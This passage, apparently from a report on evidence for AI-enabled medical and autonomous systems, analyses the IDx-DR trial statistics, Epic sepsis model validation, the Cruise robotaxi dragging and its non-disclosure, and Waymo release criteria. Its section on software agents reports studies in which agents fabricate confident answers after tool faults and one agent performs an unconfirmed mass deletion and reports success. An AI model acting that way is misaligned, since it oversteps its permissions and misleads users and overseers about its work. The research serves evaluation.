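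This was a demanding reference, because the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the program's images covered. IDx-DR found 87% of cases in the clinics. An almost identical version had found 97% in a laboratory study, where the experts graded the same images that the program analyzed.

IDx, the company that made the program, paid for the trial. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and held the results in escrow until the data were final, so that IDx could not adjust either.

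| Measure | Count | Estimate (95% interval) | Published endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the program detected | 173 of 198 | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 85% |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the program cleared | 556 of 621 | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 82.5% |
| Share of graded patients for whom the program gave a result | 819 of 852 | 96.1% (94.6% to 97.3%) | None stated |

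The first two estimates differ slightly from the raw fractions because they come from a statistical model. Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out patients with high blood sugar so that enough participants would have the disease. The model corrects the specificity for this change.

### The hypothesis behind the endpoint

Abràmoff and colleagues report that sensitivity exceeded its 85% endpoint. The estimate was above 85%, but its confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be a few points below the endpoint. If it were exactly 85%, the detector would still find 173 or more of the 198 cases in about one in five trials of this size.

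IDx-DR passed because the formal test used lower thresholds than the published endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Those endpoints were the alternative hypotheses, the performance that the researchers assumed when they worked out how many patients they needed. To succeed, they had to rule out two null hypotheses, that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting either one wrongly. They rejected both; the interval for sensitivity, for example, starts well above 75%.

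| Possible true sensitivity | Patients missed per 1,000 with the disease | Status after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (null hypothesis) | 250 | Ruled out |
| 81.8% (lower end of the interval) | 182 | Just compatible with the data |
| 85% (published endpoint) | 150 | Compatible with the data |
| 87.2% (estimate) | 128 | Best estimate |

IDx-DR would have had to find about 179 of the 198 cases, or 90%, to rule out a sensitivity below 85% by the same standard. Specificity does not have this problem, because the lower end of its interval is above both the null hypothesis and the endpoint.

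The FDA's later advice supports this reading. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, warns that comparing only the estimate with the goal ignores statistical uncertainty and is generally unacceptable as the main analysis. Developers should compare the confidence limit with the goal. By that rule, IDx-DR passed a threshold of 75%, though anyone who sees only "endpoint 85%, result 87%" will think the threshold was 85%.

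Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the 85% threshold reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. The second reason is practical and unrelated to how many missed cases are tolerable. For clinical context, they cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale.

### The case for fixed thresholds

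The trial still shows why regulators like thresholds. The detector's measured sensitivity depends on how severe the disease must be and whether the reference includes the scan. It ranges from 84.2% for swelling at the centre of the retina, as seen on the scan, to 97.4% for sight-threatening disease seen in photographs. A company free to choose its measure afterwards could have advertised 97.4%. The protocol had named the main measure in advance, so the result that counted was 87.2%. In the ACAS Xu work, by contrast, 35 violations became acceptable only after the networks had failed the requirement.

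Thresholds also let a clinic compare products far more easily than it could from long assurance cases. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this type of device lists later products from AEYE Health and Eyenuk. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested AEYE Health's program for the same degree of disease, also in patients without an earlier diagnosis. A clinic comparing such results still has to check that the trials used similar patients and reference standards, since 87% on difficult cases may be a better result than 90% on easy ones.

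Perhaps the best reason to fix a threshold in advance is that it stops the developer from explaining away a poor result. The developer usually writes the assurance case, knows the product better than any reviewer does, and wants to sell it, and every step of a long argument gives it a chance to do so. If the threshold is 75% and the lower limit is 72%, the product has failed, however good the explanation. The rule protects developers too, because a regulator who has agreed to a threshold can't easily raise it after seeing the result.

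An assurance case can include a threshold as the acceptance criterion for one of its claims. The rest of the case then has to cover the patients and conditions that the threshold leaves out.

### Patients outside the headline figure

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, limits the device's intended use to adults with diagnosed diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms. The device works with one model of camera. IDx submitted no evidence on children. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and people who had had laser treatment or surgery on the retina. The evidence therefore doesn't cover a patient who comes to the clinic because her sight has blurred, even if she has never had an eye examination.

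The summary also includes warnings about other diseases. For example, IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma. In the trial, the experts noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 patients, and the program flagged only five of them.

The sensitivity calculation leaves out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial, including 40 who had no complete grade from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the program was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, which still narrowly passes the test against 75%.

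The other 33 had a reference grade but no result from the program, and ten of them had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity is 173 out of 208, or 83.2%. But the instructions tell clinics to retest or refer anyone without a result. If every clinic does so and all ten patients reach a specialist, the screening process finds 183 of the 208, or 88.0%. That gain of nearly five points depends on whether clinics follow the instruction, so a package should include evidence that they do.

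The FDA's draft guidance uses two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease to explain why rejected images matter. Both apps use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs. That app will probably look more accurate, because many of the photographs it rejects are difficult cases. The draft therefore recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating the results as if the model had got every rejected case wrong.

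Even the count of patients without an IDx-DR result needs checking, because the FDA's summary gives it as 33 in one passage and 38 in another. The second figure would lower the share of usable results slightly, from 96.1% to 95.6%. Readers can detect the inconsistency only because the summary gives counts as well as percentages.

### Subgroups and predictive values

Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar, lens condition or clinic on sensitivity, but this is weak evidence that the detector is equally sensitive for small groups. Only 12 of the 819 analysed patients were Asian. If the disease was as common among them as in the whole sample, about three had it, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. On the same assumption, about 56 of the 231 Black patients had it, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about nine percentage points.

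Missing results should be broken down the same way. Of 265 Black participants, 34 (13%) had no analysable result, compared with 34 of 557 white participants (6%). The paper reports no significant racial difference between the analysed and unanalysed groups, but if the two underlying rates were equal, a gap this large would appear only about once in a thousand trials. The counts combine missing reference grades with rejected photographs, so they don't establish that IDx-DR itself fails more often for Black patients. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask for separate figures for each cause.

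The results by severity are more reassuring. The program missed 25 patients in all, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. It detected 16 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling, but that rate is less certain, with an interval from 60% to 97%.

Clinics also need to know how likely a result is to be correct. The FDA's summary reports that 72.7% of positive results were correct (the positive predictive value), as were 95.7% of negative results (the negative predictive value). Both figures depend on how common the disease is, and the researchers had deliberately recruited high-risk patients. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, only about 48% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. That may be acceptable for a screening test followed by a specialist's examination, but the clinic should plan for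 the false positives.

A smaller study tested the program's consistency. Operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, using two cameras, and the program rejected five of the 240 sets of images. For each of 23 patients, all the remaining results agreed. The other patient received nine negative results and one positive.

### Writing a limitation that a user can act on

A known limitation is a condition in which the system performs worse or has not been tested. A useful description of one should include the condition, the evidence, the size of the effect and the consequence for use. The table compares, for example, a typical vague warning about cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, with one based on the trial's figures.

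| Part | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Cataract and other factors | The patient's lens is clouded, or staff cannot judge its condition |
| Evidence | None given | Trial of 892 adults at ten clinics in 2017 |
| Size of the effect | Performance may be reduced | No analysable result for 35 of 120 such patients (29%), against 38 of 772 others (5%). Some of these failures came from the reference images |
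| Consequence for use | Use with caution | If there is no result after pupil-widening drops, refer the patient to an eye specialist. Never record a missing result as negative |

A nurse who reads the weak version learns that something might go wrong but has no reason to do anything differently. With the better version, she knows what to do, and a manager whose clinic has many older patients knows to expect more referrals. The FDA's actual warning comes close to the better version in describing consequences. In it, the FDA explains that a patient without a result after the drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract and should see a specialist.

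Where there is no evidence, the size of the effect should be given as "unknown", and the consequence should usually be stricter. For example, the trial excluded patients with blurred vision, so a careful label would include that exclusion and an instruction to refer these patients directly to a specialist.

Many users never open the manual, so it helps to build a check for the limitation into the product. IDx-DR alerts the operator when a photograph is too poor to analyze and recommends pupil-dilating drops if three attempts fail. Nearly a quarter of the patients in the trial needed the drops.

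However, the FDA cautions that telling users about a significant risk, including one that affects a particular group of patients, may not control it adequately. If the program failed for a third of a clinic's patients, the right response would be to fix it or stop using it there, even if the label described the problem well.

### The Epic sepsis model and external validation

The Epic Sepsis Model had its most important tests after it went on sale, unlike IDx-DR, which had a trial in ordinary clinics first. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the first version in 2018 to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published an external validation, which tests a model on patients other than those used to develop it. They found that the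 model performed much worse than Epic had reported.

Researchers commonly measure such models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of the first version produced values from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that bought the model would therefore have had to test it on its own patients to find out whether it worked fairly well there or no better than guessing.

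Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap. One is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion, when an alert was of little use.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site, and its AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found internally. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert score at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

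| Health system | AUROC | Alert score needed to catch 60% | Alerted patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A threshold that works in one place can fail in another. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Fixed thresholds for judging a product can still be national, but a hospital may have to choose its own setting for using the product and support that choice with local evidence.

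Another limitation is that Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one, who made up 10% to 30% of cases (last column of the table). At Michigan, counting those patients as missed would reduce the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%. A useful statement of this limitation would include the 10% to 30% range and an instruction for staff to rely on their usual checks until the blood count arrives.

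Doctors in the study could see the model's alerts, which may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look better. The researchers also did not measure whether the model saved lives. In August 2025, 95 health organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

### What the FDA asks for in 2026

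The FDA made several parts of the evidence package compulsory for IDx-DR and later devices of its type. Developers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values with confidence intervals, and measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera. They must also train users, test whether the training works, and put the intended use and specific warnings on the label.

The January 2025 draft guidance would extend similar expectations to AI-enabled devices generally. It recommends that developers fix the study protocol and success criteria before validation, test on independent data, account for every enrolled patient, and keep the test data hidden from the people who build the model. Labels should describe all known limitations and give results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. Each group should be large enough to give a meaningful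 result, but it need not be large enough for a formal statistical test unless the developer makes a claim about that group. The draft also encourages developers to monitor performance after release, though the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices it clears based on their similarity to one already on sale.

The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in autumn 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made the final version a priority for its 2027 fiscal year, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The FDA (2026) had published a discussion paper in August on evaluating and monitoring medical devices that use generative AI.

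Rules for updates are more developed. In 2018, IDx had to supply a protocol defining how large a change to the program would require a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan goes further, because the FDA approves certain changes before the developer makes them. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a developer with an approved plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need one. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, noted a new section on version control and on maintaining the plans. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

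A plan for a retinal detector might allow retraining on more images from the same camera if the lower limit for sensitivity stays above 75% on a test set that the developers have never seen. The plan would not cover a new camera, because the original trial provides no evidence about it.

For an updated version of IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in 2021, the developer submitted software tests and a usability study but relied on the original trial for clinical data, according to Innolitics. For a later product with a cheaper handheld camera, which captures less of the retina, the company ran a new study at eight clinics in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The researchers call the study preregistered, but they began enrolling patients on 3 March and registered the endpoints on 29 March. The FDA had advised on the endpoints, and they may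 well have been settled before enrollment began, but the registration date can't show that.

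## The Cruise robotaxi collision of 2023: testing recovery behaviour

A clinic that gets no result from IDx-DR can send the patient to an eye specialist, but a driverless car has no fallback that is safe in every situation. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while it pulled over. Cruise had designed the pull-over manoeuvre to make the car safe after a collision.

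Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied.

### The collision and the pullover

At about 9:29 pm, the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. A woman was crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane but paused in the Nissan's. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi first touched her.

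| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and a turn to the right |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
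| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 s | The software registers mismatched wheel speeds as a malfunction and begins a stop |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi stops for good, after about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car moved again because its software had wrongly located the impact. To choose a response, the software estimated which side of the car had made contact, using tracking data from just before the collision. The pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, picked up only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which triggered a pullover to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

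The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed there. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place. Better recognition of people would not have helped at this point. Exponent found that the software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but also that, after a collision, it treats every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

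The car stopped when it did largely by luck. The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, and it ended early only because the woman's legs had disrupted the wheel speeds. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

### Fallback, minimal risk condition and graceful degradation

Fallback is what a system does when it cannot or should not continue its normal task. The UN regulation on automated driving makes fallback a legal duty. For a driverless car, it should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. Graceful degradation means giving up functions in steps, so that the system keeps those it can still perform safely.

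Cruise's cars had five degraded states. In the mildest, the car finished its shift before being repaired. In the second, it completed its trip and returned to base. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

Each of these states was designed to respond to a malfunction, but Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. The design was not good enough for the situation, which safety engineers call a functional insufficiency. A monitor for broken parts will not detect one. The car entered a degraded state only when the dragging produced something that resembled a malfunction.

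Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe the condition must be. SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not the lowest possible risk. On 5th Street, the car was safer at its first stop than at any moment afterwards, but it moved again to find a better place to stop.

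Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath it. He also recommends that it wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

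Stopping immediately can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that safeguards need their own hazard analysis. If engineers add a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, for example, they must then analyse the hazards of that system failing. By the same logic, the evidence package needed to cover the hazards, requirements and tests specific to Cruise's pullover.

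### Why a test of collision avoidance would have missed the fault

A collision avoidance test puts an obstacle in the car's path and records whether the car hits it, and how hard. The test ends at contact or when the car first stops, so it would not have covered the dragging in San Francisco, which began after both.

The robotaxi might have done well on such a test if the standard were a human driver. Exponent estimates that drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and the woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact. A reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But the robotaxi's behaviour after the impact compares poorly with a human driver's. Exponent concludes that an alert driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

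Koopman is more critical of the car's behaviour before the impact. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. By 4.8 seconds before contact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent says that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Exponent's own figures seem to support Koopman's view, because they put the last moment for effective braking about two seconds after that collision.

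Cruise could have improved all of this without fixing the fault in the pullover. No car avoids every collision, so a car's behaviour after a collision needs separate tests.

### The recall and the penalties

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed in November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations to find out when the defect could recur. The affected software dated back to October 2021, and similar simulations before the crash might have exposed the problem. Cruise reported that, with its update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. This test of the repair is necessary but covers only one collision.

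California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. In the suspension order, California DMV (2023) reasons that the pullover itself was a sign that Cruise's cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. The department also accuses Cruise of showing officials a video that ended at the first stop.

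Cruise disputed that accusation. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video, and that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted playback. The law firm did not interview the officials, and a forensic review could not establish which video they saw. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees had been told of it by then.

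The written reports also omitted the dragging. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Prosecutors announced a further $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). California's utilities commission added $112,500 for 15 days of withholding information, according to Claims Journal (2024). All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise failed to report, not for how its car drove. Cruise also paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

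The human response went badly from the start. Remote staff saw and heard the collision, but there is no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander did. Cruise's incident team first classed the event as minor and took two hours to upgrade it. A recovery test should therefore cover the people who respond as well as the car.

### How to test recovery

Testers study recovery through fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault or error and recording what follows. For a robotaxi, they might switch off a camera, cut the link to remote staff, corrupt the map or place a dummy under the car. They can run most of these tests in simulation and repeat a sample on a closed track.

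Injecting one fault at a time would probably have missed the Cruise failure. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had recorded a frontal impact, and it would already have been in an acceptable place if the map had been right. To find the failure, testers needed a person on the ground and a map error in the same trial. Pairwise coverage is meant to include such combinations, but the testers would still have had to think of putting a person on the ground.

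Six measures cover most of what a decision-maker needs to know about a recovery.

| Measure | What testers record | In the Cruise collision |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the system correctly identifies what went wrong | It registered a collision, but in the wrong place |
| Time to respond | The delay before the first protective action | 0.53 seconds from the woman's landing in the lane to the braking command |
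| State reached | Where and how the system ends up | Stationary, with the woman underneath |
| Harm on the way | Damage between the fault and the final state | About 20 feet of dragging |
| False activations | How often the fallback starts when nothing is wrong | Unknown from a single event |
| Return to service | Who allows the system to resume, and on what evidence | The software restarted the car after 0.05 seconds, with no human check |

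The next table gives invented results for an imaginary robotaxi. A stop counts as safe only if the car does no further harm before it stops, ends up where it endangers nobody, and stays there until a person clears it to move.

| Injected condition (invented data) | Trials | Correctly detected | Median time to respond | Reached a stop | Reached a safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A camera fails | 400 | 400 | 0.3 s | 400 | 396 |
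| The map has a lane edge in the wrong place | 300 | 298 | 1.1 s | 297 | 291 |
| The link to remote staff fails | 200 | 199 | 0.8 s | 198 | 196 |
| A person is under the car after a collision | 100 | 43 | 0.4 s | 99 | 41 |
| Total | 1,000 | 940 | Not pooled | 994 | 924 |

Of the 994 trials in which the car reached a stop, 70 ended in an unsafe stop, and 58 of those 70 involved a person under the car. Response time does not reveal this problem, because the car responds quickly in that row, often to the wrong diagnosis. A developer could still truthfully report that the car reached a stop in 99.4% of trials, and the Cruise car would have counted as a success by that measure.

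The overall rate of safe stops, 92.4%, depends on the mix of trials. If the testers had run the last condition only ten times, with four safe stops, the rate would have been 97.5% for the same car. The acceptance criterion should therefore apply to each condition separately, and be strictest where the harm is worst. If the developer repairs the fault and the car then stops safely in all 100 new trials with a person underneath, the true rate of unsafe stops could still be about 3%, by the rule of three.

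The repair may also make the car stop needlessly more often. Suppose the imaginary car made 5 needless stops per 10,000 fault-free trips before the repair and makes 40 after it. A fleet that completes 10,000 such trips a day would obstruct a street 40 times a day instead of 5, and some of those stops could delay an ambulance. Waymo, another robotaxi company, measures improper stops for similar reasons. If a package reports only tests with injected faults, a developer can improve every number in it by making the car stop at the slightest sign of trouble.

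### Recovery tests for software agents

Software agents also need a fallback when something goes wrong. A person can ignore a mistake in a chatbot's answer, but *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent's mistake can change files or accounts, and that an early mistake can limit which corrections are possible later. Testers need to know whether an agent detects its errors, repairs them and tells the user.

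Experiments suggest that agents often fail at the first step. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with eight working tools, including a file system and a database, and injected nine types of fault. Every task had another route to the right answer. The agents recovered correctly only 19% to 68% of the time, and 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. If a test checks only whether the agent gave an answer, it will pass an agent that invents a sales figure when the database fails, just as a test that checks only whether a car stopped would pass the Cruise car. The type of fault affected how the agents failed more than the choice of model did, so a package should break the results down by fault. Having a second model check the agent's answers against what the tools had returned raised correct recovery and reduced fabrication.

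*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes loud faults from quiet ones, which are harder to notice. A loud fault produces something an agent can read, such as a notice that a tool is unavailable. A quiet fault returns a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. The researchers checked that each fault had taken effect, since an agent may never call the broken tool. Two of the four faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. The researchers kept 1,694 of 1,920 trials and excluded the other 226, some of which would otherwise have counted as recoveries even though no fault had taken effect.

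The rules of a test can distort results in the other direction. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, either by noticing that the intended change had not happened or by rereading the tool's specification. They never recovered from runaway output that contained no valid action, but the test software ended the run whenever this happened, so they had no chance to.

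Trying to fix an error can also make it worse. *UndoBench* (2026) describes an agent that charges a customer's account but never receives the confirmation. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice. A tester who reads only the agent's final message would see a successful payment, so the test must also check the account.

*UndoBench* separates recovery from general competence, using 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios. Suppose agent A completes 90 of 100 tasks without faults, but only 45 of those 90 when testers inject a fault. Agent B completes 60 without faults, and 48 of those 60 with one. Their scores with faults are almost the same, but A recovers in half of the tasks it can otherwise complete and B in four-fifths. A buyer who can supply a reliable environment might prefer A, and one who can't should probably prefer B.

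Injected faults may not resemble the mistakes that agents make by themselves, which was also the weak point in the test of the chatbot's dose filter. *SecondChance* (2026) therefore starts from errors that agents really made. It restores the same moment just after an error for every agent tested, then scores separately whether the agent corrects the damage, leaves protected data alone, tells the user, and completes the task. Most earlier tests could not measure disclosure because they had no user in them. Cruise's experience with its regulators suggests that disclosure is an important part of recovery.

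Testers should also record how long recovery takes, because a supervisor has to decide whether to step in or wait. *When to Intervene?* (2026) presents a collection of 1,403 errors from 1,259 agent runs on computer and web tasks, and a method to predict which errors an agent will fix without help. The stakes matter as much as the prediction, because waiting ten seconds may be harmless when an agent has opened the wrong web page but far too long when it is deleting files.

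### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no copy. An evidence package should report these separately, because an agent that corrects 99 small errors and then wipes a company's records would have a recovery rate of 99%. For these actions, the useful measures are how often the agent went ahead without the approval it needed and how often it asked for approval unnecessarily.

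In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions moved from archiving a limited set of items to a sweeping deletion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and reported success. In another case, only a lack of funds prevented a $5 million transfer. A tester who counted only completed harm would have recorded that run as safe, although the agent had done nothing to prevent the loss.

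One precaution is to require a person's approval before an irreversible action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling never is. The user must approve every "always" action, and a language model judges whether each "maybe" action needs approval. The tests should cover the model's judgments, since an irreversible action that it wrongly clears will go ahead without human review.

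Fixed labels are crude, because whether someone can undo an action often depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of 536 tools into five levels, considering the details of each request and whether the system saved the earlier state. On recorded runs, their guard held back the relevant action in all 29 attacks that they could attribute, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing caught 18. The guard added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. However, with only 29 attacks, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. The levels are also open to dispute, since an AI-assisted reviewer's ratings matched theirs in only 75 of 148 cases.

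In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi also found that recovery depends on what the system had saved and what had changed since. A backup from Monday can reverse Tuesday's deletion, but restoring it may erase Wednesday's work. A package that describes an action as reversible should therefore state which backup the claim relies on, how old that backup may be, and when someone last restored the system from one.

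## Waymo's release decisions: combining twelve kinds of evidence

Cruise's recall concerned a single fault, but a company releasing new driving software has to weigh everything it knows about the car, from crash rates to unfixed bugs. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, holds such a review before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new cities or introduces new vehicle models, according to its *Safe to Deploy*. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that the reviewers apply. All nine authors worked for Waymo. The journal version (Favaro, 2026) has the same twelve criteria.

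The car industry usually defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Under the international standard ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances. Measurement alone can't determine whether a risk is unreasonable, because someone has to decide how much risk people should accept.

### The twelve criteria

The criteria fall into three groups: the design of the system, the way it drives, and the way Waymo finds and handles problems.

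| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines | Basis for judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | System safety | Causes of hazards, from broken parts to foreseeable misuse | Risk targets, completed analyses, and judgement of their quality |
| Design | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Judgement, for example with a risk matrix |
| Design | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests | Pass or fail for each test, then judgement of the risk from any gap |
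| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start | Minimum scores and a human benchmark |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity | Human benchmark |
| Driving | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and strandings | Target rates |
| Driving | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules | Minimum scores, target rates, and review of selected events |
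| Driving | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judgement, using results from the other criteria |
| Driving | High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury | Coverage, performance and judgement |
| Problems | Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm | A decision on every bug in scope |
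| Problems | Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | A risk matrix, with deadlines for resolving larger risks |
| Problems | Field safety | New hazards that appear in service | Judgement, with the option of suspending the service |

Of the twelve criteria, only collision avoidance testing and rules of the road have explicit minimum passing scores. Collision avoidance testing and predicted collision risk compare the car directly with human drivers. The other nine criteria rest on Waymo's own targets, completed work or expert judgement. Often there is no alternative. For example, nobody has a human benchmark for resistance to hacking.

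Even the pass or fail tests leave room for judgement, because a requirement that has not passed its tests does not automatically block the release. The reviewers estimate the resulting risk and track it if it is above "very low".

### Collisions avoided and collisions predicted

Collision avoidance testing covers conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car cutting in. Waymo compares its software's predicted response with that of a reference driver. One reference, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), models a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard. This is a higher standard than average human driving, since some drivers are drunk or looking at a phone.

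The software gains on a scenario if it does better than the reference driver and loses if it does worse. It can do better by avoiding a collision or by colliding in a way that is less likely to injure someone. Waymo grades related scenarios as a group and sets a minimum score for each group. The table gives invented results for a group of 100 scenarios.

| Invented data | Reference driver avoids the collision | Reference driver collides |
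|---|---|---|
| Software avoids the collision | 70 | 14 |
| Software collides | 4 | 12 |

Suppose each gain counts as +1 and each loss as −1, and the 12 shared collisions are equally severe. The group's score is then 14 − 4 = +10. If the minimum is +5, the release passes, even though an attentive human would have avoided four of its collisions. If all four involved a cyclist at night, the group score would hide that weakness. Waymo separately analyzes vulnerable road users across all the criteria to find clusters like this one.

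These tests can't establish how often conflicts arise on the road, or how many the robotaxi itself causes. For that, Waymo predicts a collision rate per million miles at each level of severity. It starts from collisions and near-collisions in testing and earlier service, then adds counterfactual simulations, which estimate what would have happened if, for example, the car had been running different software.

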